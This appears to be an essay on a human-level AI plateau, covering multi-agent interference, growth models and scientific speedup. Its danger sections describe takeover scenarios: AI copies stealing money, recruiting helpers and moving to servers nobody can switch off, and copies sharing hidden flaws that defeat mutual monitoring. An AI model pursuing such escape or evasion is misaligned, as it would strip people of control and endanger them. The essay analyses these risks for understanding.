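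Benchmark prices may not reflect the cost of real work, which includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking results. Companies can also sell below cost while investors cover their losses. So far, they have put much of the savings into more capable models that do more computation. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), running the most advanced models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. If AI reached a plateau, companies would have less reason to spend the savings this way, unless longer reasoning still helped.

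### Shared blind spots

A million copies of one expert aren't worth a million different experts. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the answers of N copies reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent answers would:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent experts, and adding another million changes almost nothing.

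The true correlation will vary by task, but copies do behave remarkably alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their part of the project the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though the agents could talk to one another.

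Copies are more useful to one another when they have different information. The copies that reviewed Bun's code saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught serious faults in code that compiled and looked plausible. This works for mistakes that the model can recognize when it starts fresh, but a reviewer with the same weights has the same gaps in its knowledge.

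### Getting in each other's way

Copies also interfere with each other, which is one reason the stepping-on-toes parameter is below 1. About two minutes into the main translation of Bun, one copy set aside the unfinished changes in a folder they all shared. Another restored them, and then a third command erased unsaved work. Sumner banned such commands and divided the copies among four folders.

How much this matters depends on the work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, using a shared forum to coordinate. The group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. About half of the flaws the group found were in places the separate agents had not been told to search. Where both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Flaws in different files are mostly unrelated, so extra agents rarely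 interfered with the others' work.

Building a game together was much harder, and all the games were bad. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, the share of proposed changes that made it into the finished program fell, steeply for older models. Some newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted, which suggests that better training can reduce the problem.

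A group of agents can do worse than a single agent. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, but each agent also knew something the others didn't. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of agents will bring dramatic gains in ability.

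Checking the results can also take longer than producing them. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key. In the same project, Claude found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method, but that attack is far too large to run. Claude developed it in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. More copies of Claude would have produced more such results for the same two people to check.

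## What a plateau at human level would mean for growth, science and risk

Even with these weaknesses, AI that only matched human experts could change the economy more than earlier machines did, because a company that needed more expert work could buy more AI. Raising and educating a person takes more than twenty years, so a country cannot double its workforce by next year, however much it spends. The number of people who can work and have ideas has therefore limited how fast income per person can grow.

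### Growth when money can buy workers

Economists often describe a country's output with this equation:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the number of workers and α is the share of tasks that machines do. A is now the technology of the whole economy instead of algorithmic efficiency. If α is one-third, doubling K raises output by only 26% but doubles the amount of K that wears out each year. If technology and the workforce stay the same, all investment eventually goes to replacing what wears out, and the economy stops growing. Income per person can keep growing only if technology keeps improving, which in Charles Jones's model depends in the long run on population growth.

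Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider what happens if machines do every task. Workers then drop out of the equation:

Y = A K

Doubling the machines now doubles output. If the country invests a share s of its output and a share δ of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows by sA − δ. Technology may also improve, at a rate g, so:

growth rate of output = g + sA − δ

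*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes an economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year and produces $40 of output a year for every $100 of capital. If those figures still held after full automation, A would be 0.4. The table shows how fast output would then grow if technology never improved again.

| Case | s | δ | A | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
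| Figures from Jones and Tonetti | 20% | 5% | 0.4 | 3% |
| Twice the investment | 40% | 5% | 0.4 | 11% |
| Machines twice as productive | 20% | 5% | 0.8 | 11% |
| Machines that wear out four times as fast | 20% | 20% | 0.4 | −12% |

In the first row, output grows by 3% a year indefinitely, with no new ideas and no extra people. If technology also improves by 1% a year, growth starts at 4% and reaches 12% after 70 years, when the level of technology, A, has doubled. The growth rate keeps rising after that but never becomes infinite. Growth isn't guaranteed, as the last row shows. If machines wear out as quickly as AI chips might, an economy that invests 20% of its output grows only if each machine produces more than its own price every year.

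AI researchers would add to this. For the US economy as a whole, r is about 0.3, so if the number of researchers grew by 30% a year, technology would improve by about 9% a year. Human researchers can't multiply that fast for long, but AI researchers could. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines do all the research while people still produce the goods, growth can become singular, but only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly (β below 1). Jones and Tonetti use a β of 3, far above that limit. But if machines also produce the goods, the two equations give singular growth for any β, as long as investment more than replaces worn-out machines. Better technology then lets the economy build more machines, which do more research.

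These results require AI and robots that can do everything people do at a low enough cost to be worthwhile, but the AI doesn't have to be more intelligent than people.

### The tasks that machines can't do

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) doubts that this will happen quickly. US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the computer. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people aren't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate, a task of the kind Jones calls a weak link.

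Aghion and colleagues show how automation can continue for centuries without speeding up growth. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, the share left to people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, long-run output growth is steady at 1% / (1 − 0.5), or 2% a year.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while output from all the others stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share a of GDP, output is multiplied by:

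(1 / (1 − a))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinitely productive AI at every desk job would raise GDP by only 19%. If the people who used to do those jobs all moved to the remaining human tasks and were just as good at them, GDP would rise by 48%. Retraining accountants as electricians takes years, so the gain would probably be closer to 19% at first and grow over time.

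Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which automation continues. If AI continues historical trends, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060. If people must always do a few essential tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They suggest that caring for a confused patient overnight or rewiring an old building might remain human work for decades.

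These dates are rough. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its measurements of past automation come from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step the two economists call "heroic". In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation would come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that the two camps disagree mostly about how serious such bottlenecks are.

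For long-run growth, whether AI can do the last few tasks matters more than how intelligent it is. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, AI that was infinitely good at 95% of the economy would make the economy 3.6 times as large, after which growth would slow. AI and robots of ordinary human ability that could do all the work in the economy might keep it growing for as long as land, energy and raw materials lasted. An economic explosion could therefore still happen if AI levelled off at human ability, though a lack of good robots might prevent it.

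### How quickly companies would use it

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan presents work with Sayash Kapoor that predicts slow change for another reason. They expect AI's effects to take decades, however quickly the models improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the stages in their account: inventing a method, building products, persuading people to use them, and changing organizations and laws. In remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan calls the last stage the slowest and gives the example of electricity. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory.

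The wait might be shorter for human-level AI. Factories had to adapt to electricity, but an AI that could use a computer as well as a person could take over a remote employee's job without changes to the job, including the work of helping the company adapt. Changing laws and building trust would still take time. A hospital can't let AI prescribe drugs until someone has settled who is responsible for mistakes. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies.

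Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users did so every day. One survey found that use at work had fallen, while two others found that it was still rising toward 50%.

The effect on productivity is harder to see. Imas originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in studies of individual workers were not yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to those statistics, Imas concluded that they were starting to show gains from AI. One revision is weak evidence, since productivity can rise for many reasons. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts of how much AI will add to productivity growth over a decade. One is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, for a total gain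 of at most 1%, and the other is 0.7 points a year, for a total of about 7%. We can't infer much from either forecast about AI that could do entire jobs.

### Which sciences could speed up

Output figures also leave out some of what people would value most. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health could matter more than AI's effect on economic growth. How soon health improves depends on how much of medical research consists of thinking.

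Amdahl's law applies here too. If a project takes one year of thought and nine years of experiments, infinitely fast thinking shortens it by only 10%. More AI scientists could still run many projects at once, even if no single project finished much sooner.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, asks where extra intelligence stops helping. He imagines millions of AI copies that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Such AI is slightly above a plateau at human level, but much of his argument depends on the copies' speed and number. He expects them to be held back by the pace of the physical world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. The table applies these limits to several fields.

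| Field | What takes the most time | What many fast human-level AIs could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Thinking | Most of the work |
| Particle physics | Waiting for data from accelerators | Little with today's data, but they could help build a larger accelerator |
| Cell biology | Growing cells, which takes days or weeks | Choose better experiments and run many at once |
| Drug development | Trials in patients, which often take years | Find better drugs, which are easier to test |
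| Ageing | Waiting decades to see who lives longer | Find early signs that predict lifespan |

Amodei's boldest forecast is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He claims that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Some discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, a gene-editing method, but took another 25 years to see how to use it. Amodei therefore thinks more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

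The CRISPR example is ambiguous, because gene sequencing became far cheaper during those 25 years and part of the delay may have been a wait for data. Amodei accepts that experiments set a minimum time, and very much doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one. But better drugs would make some trials faster. A typical new cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. A trial that measures five-year survival, however, still takes five years.

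*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply to the essay, objects that nobody can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees, since AI might develop laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. An AI that never got past human level could find many such shortcuts by trying more ideas than people have time for. It seems reasonable to expect a large speedup in biology, but the factor of ten is a guess by Amodei, whose company sells AI.

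### Dangers from speed and numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. He estimated that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If the copies shared an aim that conflicted with people's interests, they could earn or steal money, buy more computing power, recruit human helpers and move to servers that nobody could easily switch off. Humanity would then face an opponent with similar skills and perhaps a similar number of workers.

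The numbers are plausible for the world as a whole, given the earlier estimates of how many copies could run. But many companies would own the chips, so a single company might have the equivalent of only a few million workers.

The best objection to the risk of an AI takeover is that the copies would depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. The physical tasks that hold back economic growth would also hold back a takeover, and people could use other AI systems to detect one. Agents working in groups also still interfere with each other's work. These obstacles make a sudden takeover by today's kind of AI unlikely, but they would weaken as robots did more of the physical work. Copies of one model could also share a hidden flaw, so using more of them to watch each other might not help.

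People could also misuse human-level AI. Charles Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because producing something takes every link in the chain, while an attacker has to break only one. For example, someone could use an AI excellent at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses first. This should work better for software, which a company can sometimes repair within hours, than for a new virus. Even the unusually fast COVID vaccines took nine months to approve.

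In slides on the economics of AI, Jones estimates how much it would be worth spending to prevent a catastrophe. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Spread over two decades, this would be about 5% of GDP a year. The calculation assumes the spending would remove the risk, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

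### Dangers from fast progress

Other dangers arise while AI is still improving. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement could speed up AI more than it speeds up safety research, careful decisions inside companies or society's ability to respond. If progress became ten times as fast, AI would advance by five years' worth of today's progress during a six-month safety study. Each new model would also be a larger step from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. An AI with harmful aims could also deliberately pass them on to all its successors.

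But AI could speed up safety research too. If both kinds of research became ten times as fast, the six-month study would take less than three weeks and safety research would keep up. This argument is credible for work that AI can do and a program can check, such as testing whether a model follows instructions, but much weaker for questions that people have to settle among themselves or that take months of experience with a deployed system. Ord suggests that governments or companies could limit how much AI ability increases each month, or require pauses at set levels.

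Fast progress would also widen the gap between the leading company and one a few months behind, which Ord thinks makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. A plateau would limit this danger by letting rivals catch up. If they reached it four months after the leader, the number of chips each company owned would then matter more than who had been first. But four months with millions of expert AI workers might be enough for the leader to gain a lasting advantage, for instance by breaking into its rivals' computers. A plateau would not remove any harmful aims that AI had acquired before reaching it.

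### Dangers that need more than human ability

Even a few copies of an AI far above the human range might be dangerous. They could invent weapons no expert had thought of, or make plans that people approved because they couldn't see what was wrong. Jones compares the arrival of such AI to that of an alien spaceship and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question: "How do we retain power over entities more powerful than us, forever?"

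The main reason to doubt these scenarios is that greater intelligence may not bring much more power, since even a vastly superhuman AI would face the limits Amodei lists. But those limits apply much less to writing software or persuading people, where an AI can act within seconds and see the result.

If AI stopped at human level in everything, the dangers that depend on superhuman ability would mostly disappear, but AI still wouldn't be safe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei starts worrying about risks to civilization at the same level of AI that could bring the advances in biology, only a little above the best people. AI is also unlikely to stop at the same level in every skill. It might never match a good manager but still be far better than any person at finding flaws in software, which could be enough to do enormous damage.
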